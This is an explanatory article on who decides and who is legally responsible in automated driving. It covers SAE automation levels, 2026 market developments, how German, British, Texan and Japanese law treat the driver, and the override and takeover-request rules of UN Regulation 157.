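# Who controls the decision in automated driving: operator rights, service contracts and the right to take manual control

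## Which decisions a car trip involves and who can make them

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of a driver's work in traffic. Current systems range from driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, to taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. People often argue about who is "in control" of such cars. There is rarely a single answer, because a trip involves many decisions and software takes over some of them much earlier than others.

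A woman drives across Austin, Texas, on a wet evening to have dinner with her brother. She decides whether to go, when to leave, and whether to take the freeway or the city streets. On the freeway she picks a speed and overtakes a slow lorry. When a car ahead brakes, she brakes too, perhaps before she has consciously noticed the danger. Throughout the trip she makes small steering corrections that she could not list afterwards. Near her brother's house, a police officer is waving traffic away from a crash, and she stops even though the light is green.

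In 1985 J. A. Michon, who studied driver behaviour, sorted driving decisions into three layers, and engineers still use the scheme. Strategic decisions cover whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres, such as what speed to choose and whether to overtake. Operational decisions are the split-second ones about steering, accelerating and braking. Stopping when an officer signals involves two layers, because the driver has to recognise the signal and choose where to stop (tactical) and then press the brake (operational).

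### What software takes over at each level

The field's standard vocabulary rests on these layers. It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016; SAE is an association that writes technical standards, and the edition of April 2021 is the current one. SAE defines the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task") as all the real-time operational and tactical work of running a vehicle in traffic. That work has six parts:

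- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings and preparing a response
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals

The definition of the driving task excludes strategic decisions, such as choosing the brother's house as the destination or choosing to take the freeway.

SAE's six levels describe how a person and a system divide the driving task and who responds when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design (the fallback).

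| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and choosing manoeuvres | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Software does one of the two, the driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Software | Driver, who supervises the software | Driver |
| 3 | Software | Software | A person in the car, when the system asks |
| 4 | Software, under set conditions | Software | Software |
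| 5 | Software, wherever a typical driver could drive | Software | Software |

SAE calls the hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS, from Level 3 upwards. Trip planning has no column because people keep it at every level by definition, even when navigation software helps. However, SAE recognizes that a company running a driverless fleet may automate the timing, the route and even the choice of destination, in line with purposes it has set.

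One part of the table fits today's Level 2 cars badly. Tesla's newly released Chinese version of its assistance software changes lanes, takes exits, goes around obstacles and turns at junctions, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). These manoeuvres belong to the tactical layer, and the software chooses them. Tesla still classes the system as Level 2, which the standard permits because a level records the role the manufacturer intends for the person, not how much the software can do. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level from outside. A Level 2 driver may therefore travel a long way without choosing any manoeuvres and still be the driver throughout.

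People also keep their role when they neglect it. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a person who has a duty to take over at Level 3 still has that duty after falling asleep. The level depends on which feature is running, so one car can offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2 and automated parking at Level 4, and the user's role changes with each.

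### Where the software may drive, and what happens when it cannot go on

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operating domain, which SAE calls the "operational design domain". It consists of the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. A narrow domain can make a capable system useless for a particular trip. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system in the United States, Drive Pilot, that worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour, as Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It could not be used for a wet evening drive on a Texas freeway.

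SAE notes that a manufacturer may set these limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones. Who judges whether conditions suit the system depends on the level of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on. At Levels 3 and 4, the system must monitor its own limits and block activation outside them, so the manufacturer has in effect made that judgement before the trip begins.

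Level 3 depends on a fallback user, who must be fit and qualified to drive. This person may look away from the road but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. SAE compares the required attention to noticing a telephone ring without having monitored it. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Some failures occur without a request, such as a burst tyre, when SAE expects the fallback user to feel the car pull to one side and respond.

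Nobody in a Level 4 car has a duty to take over from the system. The person in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 motorway system is a passenger while it runs, and may sleep past the exit. If that happens, the system must bring the car to a safe stop without help, which is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The car might pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on or stop in its lane, and some vehicles may return to their depot. SAE's term, "minimal risk condition", refers to the end state instead of the manoeuvre. Some Level 3 cars also stop by themselves, for instance in their lane when the fallback user ignores a takeover request. They are still Level 3 because a Level 4 system must be able to manage the fallback whenever the need arises, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person in some cases.

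### What is on the road in December 2026

Supervised driver assistance is by far the easiest of these systems to buy. Tesla reports 1.74 million paying customers for FSD (Supervised), which it offers in around 20 markets and calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and China. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved it in April, stating explicitly that it is driver assistance and the driver stays responsible. Mercedes offers a rival system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers the car to a destination the driver names. Langness (2026) tried it in San Francisco for *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*.

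Tesla keeps postponing unsupervised driving in customers' own cars. Elon Musk said in April that it would "probably" arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that by October the target was the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that join the company's taxi fleet inside its service zones. These delays make Musk's newer forecast, that unsupervised driving will work worldwide in 2027, somewhat less credible.

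Carmakers have pulled back from eyes-off systems, at least in Europe and the United States. BMW sold its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to the middle of 2026 for use on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. The facelifted 7 Series does not offer it, though development continues, according to Padeanu's (2026) *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and EQS and has set no date for a successor, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

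S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes level 3's lag to high cost, low usefulness, weak demand and slow regulation. The cost is high partly because the system makes the driving decisions while the driver looks elsewhere. That driver cannot catch a failure at once, so Drive Pilot has backup steering, brakes and power supply. BMW's supervised motorway assistant, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, is useful on far more of a normal journey than Drive Pilot.

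China is cautiously moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 saloons, one from Changan for expressways in Chongqing and one from Arcfox for three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) calls these approvals conditional and reports that a second batch is in preparation.

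Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's Model Y Robotaxis keep their manual controls (steering wheel, pedals and gear selector), while Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab's first public rides took place in Austin in September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). BGR's *What's The Difference Between A Tesla Cybercab And A Robotaxi?* reports that Waymo stopped all its freeway rides in the United States in November, after California withdrew permission for them.

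| Class | Products | What the person inside must do | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driver assistance (Level 2) | Tesla FSD (Supervised); BMW motorway assistant | Watch the road constantly and step in | On sale |
| Eyes-off systems (Level 3) | BMW Personal Pilot L3; Mercedes Drive Pilot | Take over on request | Absent from the updated 7 Series, S-Class and EQS |
| | Changan and Arcfox saloons | Take over on request | Conditional approval in China, up to 50 and 80 km/h on set roads |
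| Driverless taxis with manual controls | Waymo; Tesla Model Y Robotaxi | Nothing | Public rides in several US cities; Tesla keeps a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Vehicles without manual controls | Tesla Cybercab | Nothing, and cannot drive | Public rides in Austin and Dallas; on sale to invited buyers |

### The people and companies with a say

In a car without automation, the driver makes nearly every decision in all three layers. Automation shifts many of these decisions to people outside the car. The roles of the people inside depend on what the software is doing, so someone can go from driver to fallback user and back without changing seats.

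In SAE's scheme, ownership alone does not give someone a role. An owner counts as a driver while driving and as a dispatcher when sending the car out by itself. SAE gives the example of an owner sending a Level 5 car to the airport to fetch the family. Passengers have no part in operating the vehicle, though they commonly choose the destination.

The manufacturer makes most of its decisions before the trip. It sets the system's automation level, its operating domain and its proper use. It also writes or trains the software that determines how readily the car overtakes a lorry, and can later change that software through an over-the-air update.

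A fleet company takes on much of the strategic layer. SAE lists its possible functions: checking that vehicles are ready, putting them into service, authorising each trip and its route, summoning help, and dealing with the police and emergency services. Its remote staff can also assist the system or drive the vehicle. In remote assistance, they advise the system, which keeps performing the driving task. If a car has stopped for a large object in its lane, an assistant may look through the cameras, see that it is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers and brakes it. The assistants' training is based partly on voluntary guidance, which AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, extended in August to cover qualifications, recurrent training and the design of the assistants' screens.

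Police officers have authority over the trip but no role in operating the car. According to SAE, an officer who announces by loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, only someone who creates conditions that the system must sense. Who obeys the officer depends on the level of automation. In Austin it was the woman at the wheel. A Level 3 system that encounters a police diversion may hand the driving back to the fallback user. A driverless taxi has to respond itself, perhaps with help from remote staff.

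Regulators decide which of these arrangements are allowed. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises, requires manufacturers to show that a system can safely perform the entire "Dynamic Driving Task", an engineering term from SAE.

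### Four meanings of "control"

SAE avoids the word "control" for the division of roles and strongly discourages others from using it that way. The term has separate technical, legal and popular meanings, and the remark that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car. The advice for anyone who does use the word is to qualify it carefully. For the question of who decides, four meanings need separating:

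- **Physical ability to act.** A person has it if turning the wheel, pressing the pedal or pushing a button changes what the car does.
- **Legal permission to act.** The law may forbid what the car makes possible. S&P Global notes that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving, while the United States never formally did.
- **Contractual permission to act.** The manufacturer or fleet company may grant or withhold a function by agreement. American owners of Drive Pilot had bought the hardware, and still had to pay $2,500 a year to activate it.
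- **Responsibility for the result.** Somebody answers for a crash or a traffic offence, whether or not that person could have prevented it.

In an old car the driver usually has all four. They come apart if the woman in Austin buys a Cybercab, which Tesla began selling to invited customers in November for $29,990. She has no physical ability to steer or brake, because the car has no wheel or pedals. (SAE notes that passengers in such vehicles may still be able to demand a stop, for example with an emergency lever.)

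A Cybercab owner needs Tesla's contractual permission to use the car. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reports that the car cannot be used without a $299 monthly subscription, that it works only inside Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida, and that owners may not earn money with it. SAE's definitions leave the choice of destination to the user, but Tesla's contract limits that choice to places inside its service areas.

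Tesla was also the first to decide that the car could legally be on the road, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has asked Tesla 21 questions about that certification, including how the car meets rules on manual controls. Tesla answered on October 30, and its answers are confidential.

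Responsibility is the hardest of the four to assign. If she had taken a Model Y with the supervised system, she could have taken the wheel at any moment and would have been responsible for the driving, including manoeuvres the software chose. In the Cybercab she is a passenger and has no wheel to take. S&P Global says without qualification that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, but SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and they do not bind a court. Whether Tesla, the owner or somebody else is responsible for a Cybercab's mistake depends on whom the applicable statute names as the driver or operator.

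## Who the law treats as the driver

In most of Europe, legislators had to fit their laws on drivers and operators to a 1968 treaty written on the assumption that a human would be driving.

### The Vienna Convention

The Convention on Road Traffic, concluded in Vienna in 1968, harmonises traffic rules so that people can drive across borders. Three of its rules stood in the way of automation. They appear in the University of Oslo's *Convention on Road Traffic*, which gives the text as it stood before 2016:

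- Every moving vehicle must have a driver (Article 8, paragraph 1).
- Every driver must at all times be able to control the vehicle (Article 8, paragraph 5).
- Every driver must have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so as to take due care and be able to perform any manoeuvre required (Article 13, paragraph 1).

The convention defines a driver as "any person who drives" a vehicle or guides cattle along a road, in the version published by Overheid.nl (2022), the Dutch government's legal portal. Because a person guiding cattle does not control each animal's every step, lawyers had some room to argue that control need not mean hands on a wheel. Smith (2020), an American law professor, describes competing interpretations of the driver requirement and asks how far countries should rely on deliberate ambiguity to meet it. An older convention, concluded in Geneva in 1949 and binding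 on the United States and Japan, also contains the requirement.

The 2016 amendment, paragraph 5bis of Article 8, left the need for a driver alone and changed what counts as control. It concerns "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven", and it accepts them in either of two cases. One is that the system meets international technical rules on how vehicles are built, equipped and used. The other, for systems that do not meet those rules, is that the driver can override the system or switch it off. People often describe the amendment as a guarantee that the human can always override. The text is weaker than that, because a system that meets the international rules complies whether or not it has an override. (In practice the UN's own rules for steering assistance and Level 3 systems require one.)

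The amendment took effect for Germany on 23 March 2016. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, Level 3 was unlawful or at least problematic before then because it allows the driver to turn to other things.

Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, allows a car with nobody driving to meet the requirement to have a driver. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published the text in its *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020). The requirement "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical regulations, any applicable international instrument, and the country's legislation on operation. This applies only within that country's territory.

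Seven governments, including Belgium, France and Sweden, wrote an explanatory memorandum to Article 34bis. They note that the article does not apply to the systems covered by the 2016 amendment, so a person using driver assistance cannot rely on it, and that no country has to accept automated driving just because a neighbour does.

Article 34bis removes a legal obstacle to automated driving without making the software a driver, and leaves each country to decide who pays a fine and who must be ready to step in. Countries may keep different answers even as their technical rules converge. The UN regulation on automated driving systems that governments adopted in June 2026 should take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under one of the two agreements it was adopted under, a system approved in one member country can be sold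 in the others without further checks. A car could then be on sale in two countries but have a legal driver in only one of them. As of 2025, a UN expert group was working on a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic to fill this gap, and had scheduled a meeting for December 2025.

### Germany: whoever switches the system on is the driver

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, as amended in May 2026; official online edition, Gesetze im Internet), has separate rules for "automated" and "autonomous" driving. Sections 1a and 1b cover automated driving, which corresponds to Level 3. Sections 1d to 1l cover autonomous driving, meaning Level 4 vehicles inside areas that the authorities have approved.

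For Level 3, section 1a allows only systems that the driver can override or deactivate by hand at any time, so German law is stricter on this point than the treaty. Anyone who activates such a system and uses it to control the car is the driver, even while not steering, and therefore receives any traffic ticket. However, a German traffic fine requires fault, and section 1b allows the driver to turn their attention away from traffic. A driver who was using the system properly when it exceeded the speed limit would probably have a good defence.

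Section 1b requires the driver to stay alert enough to take back control without delay, either when the system asks or when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for proper use no longer hold. If the system keeps going through thick snow that it was never meant to handle, the driver cannot wait for a takeover request. Taking the wheel changes little in law because the person was already the driver, but it does end the permission to look away.

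Modifying a Level 2 car does not release its driver from the ordinary rules. The Bavarian Supreme Court ruled (BayObLG, *Beschluss v. 21.10.2024*, 2024) that the automation level is a general classification of the model, and that tampering which raises one car to a higher level does not change it.

Level 4 vehicles have no driver. The act gives part of the driver's work to a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the vehicle must stop rather than decide by itself to break the rule. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, but does not have to watch the trip continuously. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry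 it out and must bring itself to a safe stop.

Occupants of a German driverless vehicle can also deactivate the system at any time, after which the vehicle must perform its minimal risk manoeuvre. This gives them a right to stop the vehicle but not to drive it.

It is harder to say who should get the ticket here, because the act's list of duties names nobody who stands in for the driver when the vehicle runs a red light. The vehicle itself must obey the rules that apply to drivers. Its keeper (the person or company that runs it on their own account) must maintain it, make sure the other traffic rules are followed and ensure that somebody does the supervisor's job. The supervisor is responsible for their own duties. The authorities act mainly through the vehicle's operating permit or the approval of its operating area, and an objection does not suspend the withdrawal of either.

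### Great Britain: immunity for the person in the driving seat

Parliament took nearly the opposite approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Where a German driver keeps the title and gains some freedom, the British act creates a new status, the "user-in-charge". Under section 46 a person has that status when three things are true:

- the vehicle has official authorisation as an automated vehicle, with a feature authorised for use by a user-in-charge
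- that feature is running
- the person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it

A user-in-charge is not liable for the manner of driving (section 47). Section 48 makes exceptions, chiefly for someone who lets the time allowed by a takeover request run out. In all other respects the user-in-charge is liable as a driver (section 49), for example if the vehicle is uninsured.

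Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for the way it drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. A regulator can fine that company or order it to put things right, but no one receives a ticket in the usual sense for the car's driving, and the company does not appear before magistrates for speeding.

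The user-in-charge must be able to take over. On journeys without one, a licensed operator oversees the vehicle. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes the operator's job as detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight becomes an offence under section 53 of the Act.

Taking the wheel has a much greater legal effect than it does in Germany. A person who is controlling the car no longer falls within section 46 and loses the immunity for whatever happens next.

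Very little of this is in force yet. The official text, updated to 12 June 2026, still marks all of Part 2, which contains the user-in-charge rules, as "prospective", meaning that it has never come into force or has no date for doing so. The transport secretary brought Part 5, on permits for automated passenger services, into force from 15 May, with a few exceptions listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026). In 2025 the government was aiming to have the full act working in the second half of 2027. Until the immunity starts, the person in the driving seat in Britain has the same duties as any other driver.

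### American states: the system as operator

American traffic law is mainly state law, and several states have gone further than Europe by making the software itself the legal operator. In Texas, the Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017) made the system's owner the operator, and its *S.B. No. 2807*, in force since September 2025, gave that role to the system itself. Florida's section 316.85, as rewritten in 2019, and Arizona's section 28-9702, from 2021, use similar wording.

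| Law | Operator while the system is on | For what purpose | Who receives the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017 | Owner of the automated driving system | Compliance with traffic law only | That owner |
| Texas, 2025 | The system | In general, including compliance with traffic law | The vehicle's owner, or the company that holds a state authorisation |
| Florida, 2019 | The system, whether or not anyone is in the car | The state's traffic chapter, unless the context requires otherwise | Not specified |
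| Arizona, 2021 | The system | Compliance with traffic and vehicle law | For cars with no human driver, whoever filed the required statement with the state |

Software cannot pay a fine, so a law that names it as the operator must also say who receives the ticket. Under Texas's current rule, if the woman in Austin buys a Cybercab and it runs a red light on a private trip, she gets the ticket as the owner, even though the car has no steering wheel or pedals she could have used to prevent it. If the car is running under an authorisation that Tesla holds, the ticket goes to Tesla. California instead lets police send a notice to the manufacturer.

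Florida's earlier law, from 2012, was similar to the German one. It treated whoever switched on the system as the operator, even if they were not in the car.

The Texas act also does not specify who receives the ticket when a car speeds while a Level 3 system is driving. Its definition of an automated driving system includes Level 3, so the system is the operator while it runs. But the ticketing provision applies only to an "automated motor vehicle", which the act limits to Levels 4 and 5.

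At Levels 4 and 5, Texas requires neither a licensed driver nor a human able to intervene, but the vehicle must be able to stop safely if the system fails. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver also needs a state authorisation and must give the police a plan that includes a way for emergency services to reach a support specialist. The motor vehicle department can restrict or revoke an authorisation, while state and local police enforce the law on the road, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

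Being the operator under traffic law does not in itself make anyone liable for damages. Hopper's *H.B. No. 5117*, a bill introduced in Texas in 2025, proposed treating the system's manufacturer as the operator when courts decide who is liable for a collision. The law Texas enacted that year has no such clause, so injured people must rely on general rules of negligence and product liability.

In Texas, the legal status of a person who takes the wheel depends on whether the automated driving system is still "engaged", a term the act does not define. If the system switches off, the person is driving in the ordinary way. If it stays on, the system remains the operator, but the person is also a "human driver", the act's term for anyone in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task.

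### Japan: a permit in place of a driver

Japan's Road Traffic Act has treated the use of a Level 3 system as driving since April 2020. The person in the driver's seat receives any traffic ticket and must be ready to take over, but may look at a phone or a screen while the system is working within its operating conditions. German law takes the same approach and differs only in the details.

Driverless services have had their own legal category, "specified automated operation", since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees the police. It must appoint a supervisor, either on board or at a remote monitoring station, who checks that the monitoring works and deals with police instructions and the aftermath of a crash. The supervisor does not steer. When the vehicle breaks a traffic rule there is no driver to fine, but the authorities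 can issue instructions to the company or suspend or revoke its permit.

The definition of specified automated operation excludes any trip on which somebody works the vehicle's controls in response to road and traffic conditions. If a person takes the wheel, the trip therefore no longer counts as driverless, and the ordinary rules for drivers apply.

### A passenger grabs the wheel

A car is driving itself along a city street when a van pulls out. The system has begun to brake and would stop in time, but the person in the front seat cannot know this. They grab the wheel and steer onto the pavement, where the car hits a pedestrian.

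In Germany, a person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is legally the driver both before and after taking manual control, and has the right to override the system at any time. An injured pedestrian can claim from the keeper, who is liable without fault, and from the driver, who is liable for fault. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) concludes that keeping the keeper liable leaves no gap in the protection of victims, and that the difficulty is in dividing the cost between insurers and manufacturers.

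The same movement would have greater legal consequences under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before steering, the person is a user-in-charge, with immunity for how the car drives. By steering, the person becomes a driver whom the police can prosecute for careless driving. The pedestrian's claim may also change, because the insurer is directly liable under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 only if the car was "driving itself".

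A passenger who has no driving role is a more awkward case. In *Jones v Pratt* (1983), an English court held that a front-seat passenger who briefly grabbed the wheel was not driving. In *Tyler v Whatmore* (1976), the court held that a passenger who leaned across with both hands on the wheel was driving. Both cars had somebody in the driver's seat. If a passenger in a driverless taxi grabbed the wheel and the car hit a pedestrian, a court that applied *Jones v Pratt* would find that no human was driving, and the company could fairly object that its system was not steering either. A court could avoid this by ruling that anyone who steers a car with no other driver is driving it, however briefly.

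In Texas, a passenger who grabs the wheel is the driver if the grab switches the system off. Otherwise the system is still the operator, and the taxi company would receive the ticket for the passenger's swerve. The German act gives occupants of a driverless vehicle only the right to deactivate the system, so a passenger who steers exceeds that right. In Japan, the trip would probably stop counting as driverless, although a single tug at the wheel is weak grounds for that conclusion.

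These classifications do not determine whether the person was at fault. Courts generally judge fault by what someone could see and know at the time, and they make allowance for a bad reaction to sudden danger (the "agony of the moment" in English law). That the system would have stopped in time should therefore not count as evidence of carelessness. It does count against the person on causation, because nobody would have been hurt if they had not grabbed the controls.

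The British and Texan approaches also make it legally safer to do nothing. A user-in-charge who doesn't intervene keeps the immunity even if the car hits the van, but one who steers loses it even if steering was sensible. A German Level 3 driver has less reason to do nothing, because section 1b can make it a breach of duty not to take over when the system is obviously outside the conditions it was built for. The German rule seems to create a better incentive where the person's judgement is good, and a worse one where the system's is.

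Resolving this example requires knowing what the system would have done. Keepers of German driverless vehicles must store speeds, acceleration and the times the system went on and off, and people with a claim after an accident can demand the data they need to pursue it. These records can show that the brakes were already on, but determining whether the car would have stopped short of the van takes a reconstruction. The manufacturer is the company best able to produce one, and it has an interest in the answer.

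## How a person overrides an automated driving system

German, British, Texan and Japanese law all attach consequences to the moment when a person takes the wheel. Software partly determines when that moment comes, because it compares the driver's input with thresholds the manufacturer sets.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the detailed rules for Level 3 systems on motorways. It covers what the UN calls automated lane keeping, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Manufacturers need approval under it to sell such a system in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

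To be approved, a car must meet the regulation's numbered paragraphs, which contain exceptions to the introduction's statement that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". These paragraphs also distinguish override from deactivation. An override is an input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system stays on. A single movement of the wheel can override the system and switch it off, but the system can also keep running after an override.

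### Switching the system off on purpose

The car must have a dedicated control for switching the system on and off, and the driver must be able to see it for as long as the system is driving. The design must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. It must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off. A manufacturer can do this by putting the button on the steering wheel or by checking that the driver is holding the wheel. A child who presses a dashboard button while the driver is reading should therefore not be able to leave the car with nobody steering.

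After deactivation, the person drives without continuous assistance. The car must not switch automatically to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holding the speed, presumably because a driver who has just taken over might overestimate how much the car is still doing. A corrective steering function may fade out gradually while the driver gets used to steering again. Collision safeguards such as automatic emergency braking stay on, as in manual driving.

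### Steering, braking and accelerating

A frightened driver will not look for a button, so the regulation also lays down what the ordinary controls do.

| Driver's input | Immediate effect | Does the system switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel with enough force for long enough | Overrides the steering | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel and the system does not suppress the input |
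| Braking harder than the system | Overrides the speed control | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise the system issues a takeover request |
| Accelerating | May override the speed control, within limits | As for braking, where the design accepts the input |
| Using the indicator | Takeover request | Not by itself |

For steering, the regulation requires a threshold of force and duration but gives no figures. The manufacturer chooses them and justifies them to the technical service, the body that tests the car for the approval authority. The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness. A driver counts as attentive if their gaze is mainly on the road ahead or on the mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed towards the driving. The United Nations text does not specify whether an attentive driver should need more or less force, but it is sensible to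 require less from someone watching the road than from someone watching a film, who might move the wheel by accident.

Braking overrides the speed control when the driver demands more deceleration than the system is producing. Holding a stationary car with any brake also overrides it. If the driver's hands are on the wheel, the system switches off. If they are not, the car still slows as the driver demands, but the system keeps steering and immediately issues a takeover request.

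Under the regulation, braking "shall" override the system but accelerating only "may", so a manufacturer can design a system that does not speed up when the driver presses the accelerator. A firm enough press still triggers a takeover request. A system that accepts the input must still meet the regulation's other requirements, including the minimum gap to the vehicle in front. At 60 km/h that gap is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres for a car. A driver who wants to follow more closely has to take over the driving and is then responsible for tailgating.

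### When the system may delay or suppress an input

The exceptions to "at any time" mainly concern imminent collisions. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the crash. For a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent at a distance equal to the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. This is about 28 metres at 60 km/h and 130 metres at 130 km/h, ignoring the time brakes need to build up pressure.

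Inside that distance the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by braking as hard as necessary, swerving, or both. It may also delay deactivation until the danger has passed, so if a driver presses the off button just before an impact, the car may keep braking. The regulation also lists deactivation by the driver as one of the two things that can end an emergency manoeuvre, so a manufacturer may instead let the driver's decision take effect at once.

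Under a separate paragraph, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk.

In a motorway version of the earlier case in which someone grabs the wheel, a lorry swings out and the system begins to brake, in time to stop. The driver looks up from a screen, sees the lorry and steers left, into the path of an overtaking motorcyclist. A car that uses the permission to suppress the driver's steering can stay in its lane, and nobody gets hurt. A car from another manufacturer, with the same approval, might let the driver swerve.

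The argument for suppressing the driver's input is that the sensors cover the front, sides and rear at once, while a person who has just looked up has probably seen only what is in front. But suppression depends on accurate detection. If a driver steers around debris that the system has missed, and the system also wrongly registers a vehicle in the next lane, it can block the correct response. For severe failures, the regulation allows the manufacturer to use other override strategies, which it must declare and have assessed, but a single false detection in a system that otherwise works would probably not qualify. The exception still seems reasonable because it is limited to cases where the driver's input causes the danger, though that judgement depends a lot on how often such false detections occur.

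Suppression also makes it hard to read Germany's requirement of override "at any time" literally, though the Vienna Convention leaves room for it.

### A takeover request, second by second

The driver can step in unprompted, but many handovers begin with a request from the system. The reason may be known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route, or come up on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a lorry. The driver can also trigger a takeover request by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second.

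The system also issues the request if the driver seems unavailable. It must look for signs such as blinking, eye closure or conscious movement of the head or body, and must have used at least two of them within the last 30 seconds to confirm that the driver could take over. Otherwise, it warns the driver at once and issues the request after no more than 15 seconds of warning.

When the request to take over starts, the driver gets a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's built-in displays stops. The system keeps driving and may slow down. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds, and from then on it must include a vibration unless the car is standing still. If the driver takes hold of the wheel and is attentive, the system switches off. If the driver does nothing, the system must begin its minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds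 after the request started unless the system or the car has a severe failure.

During the manoeuvre, the hazard lights come on and the car brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over at any point before it stops. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

The car travels a long way before it stops. If it holds a speed of *v* metres per second for exactly 10 seconds and then brakes at a constant 4 m/s², it covers 10*v* metres during the request and *v*²/8 metres while braking.

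| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 16.7 m/s | 36.1 m/s |
| Distance before the latest permitted escalation (4 s) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Distance during the 10-second request | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time | 14.2 s | 19.0 s |

At the higher speed, the car travels more than half a kilometre between the first warning and coming to a stop. At both speeds, it covers most of the distance during the request, but the braking distance grows faster with speed because it depends on the square of the speed.

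These totals depend on the assumptions. If the system slowed at 1 m/s² during the request, the total at 130 km/h would fall to about 396 metres. A longer request or gentler braking would raise it, and the regulation permits both.

For an event known in advance, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. On the assumptions above, a car at 130 km/h must issue the request at least 524 metres before the end of its operating domain. For an unexpected event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. This may be too late for the full sequence, so the request is better suited to ending automated driving in an orderly way than to avoiding a crash. A car at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 300 metres ahead would reach it in a little over 8 seconds. The system cannot wait for the driver, and the regulation requires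 it to be able to stop behind a blocked lane by itself.

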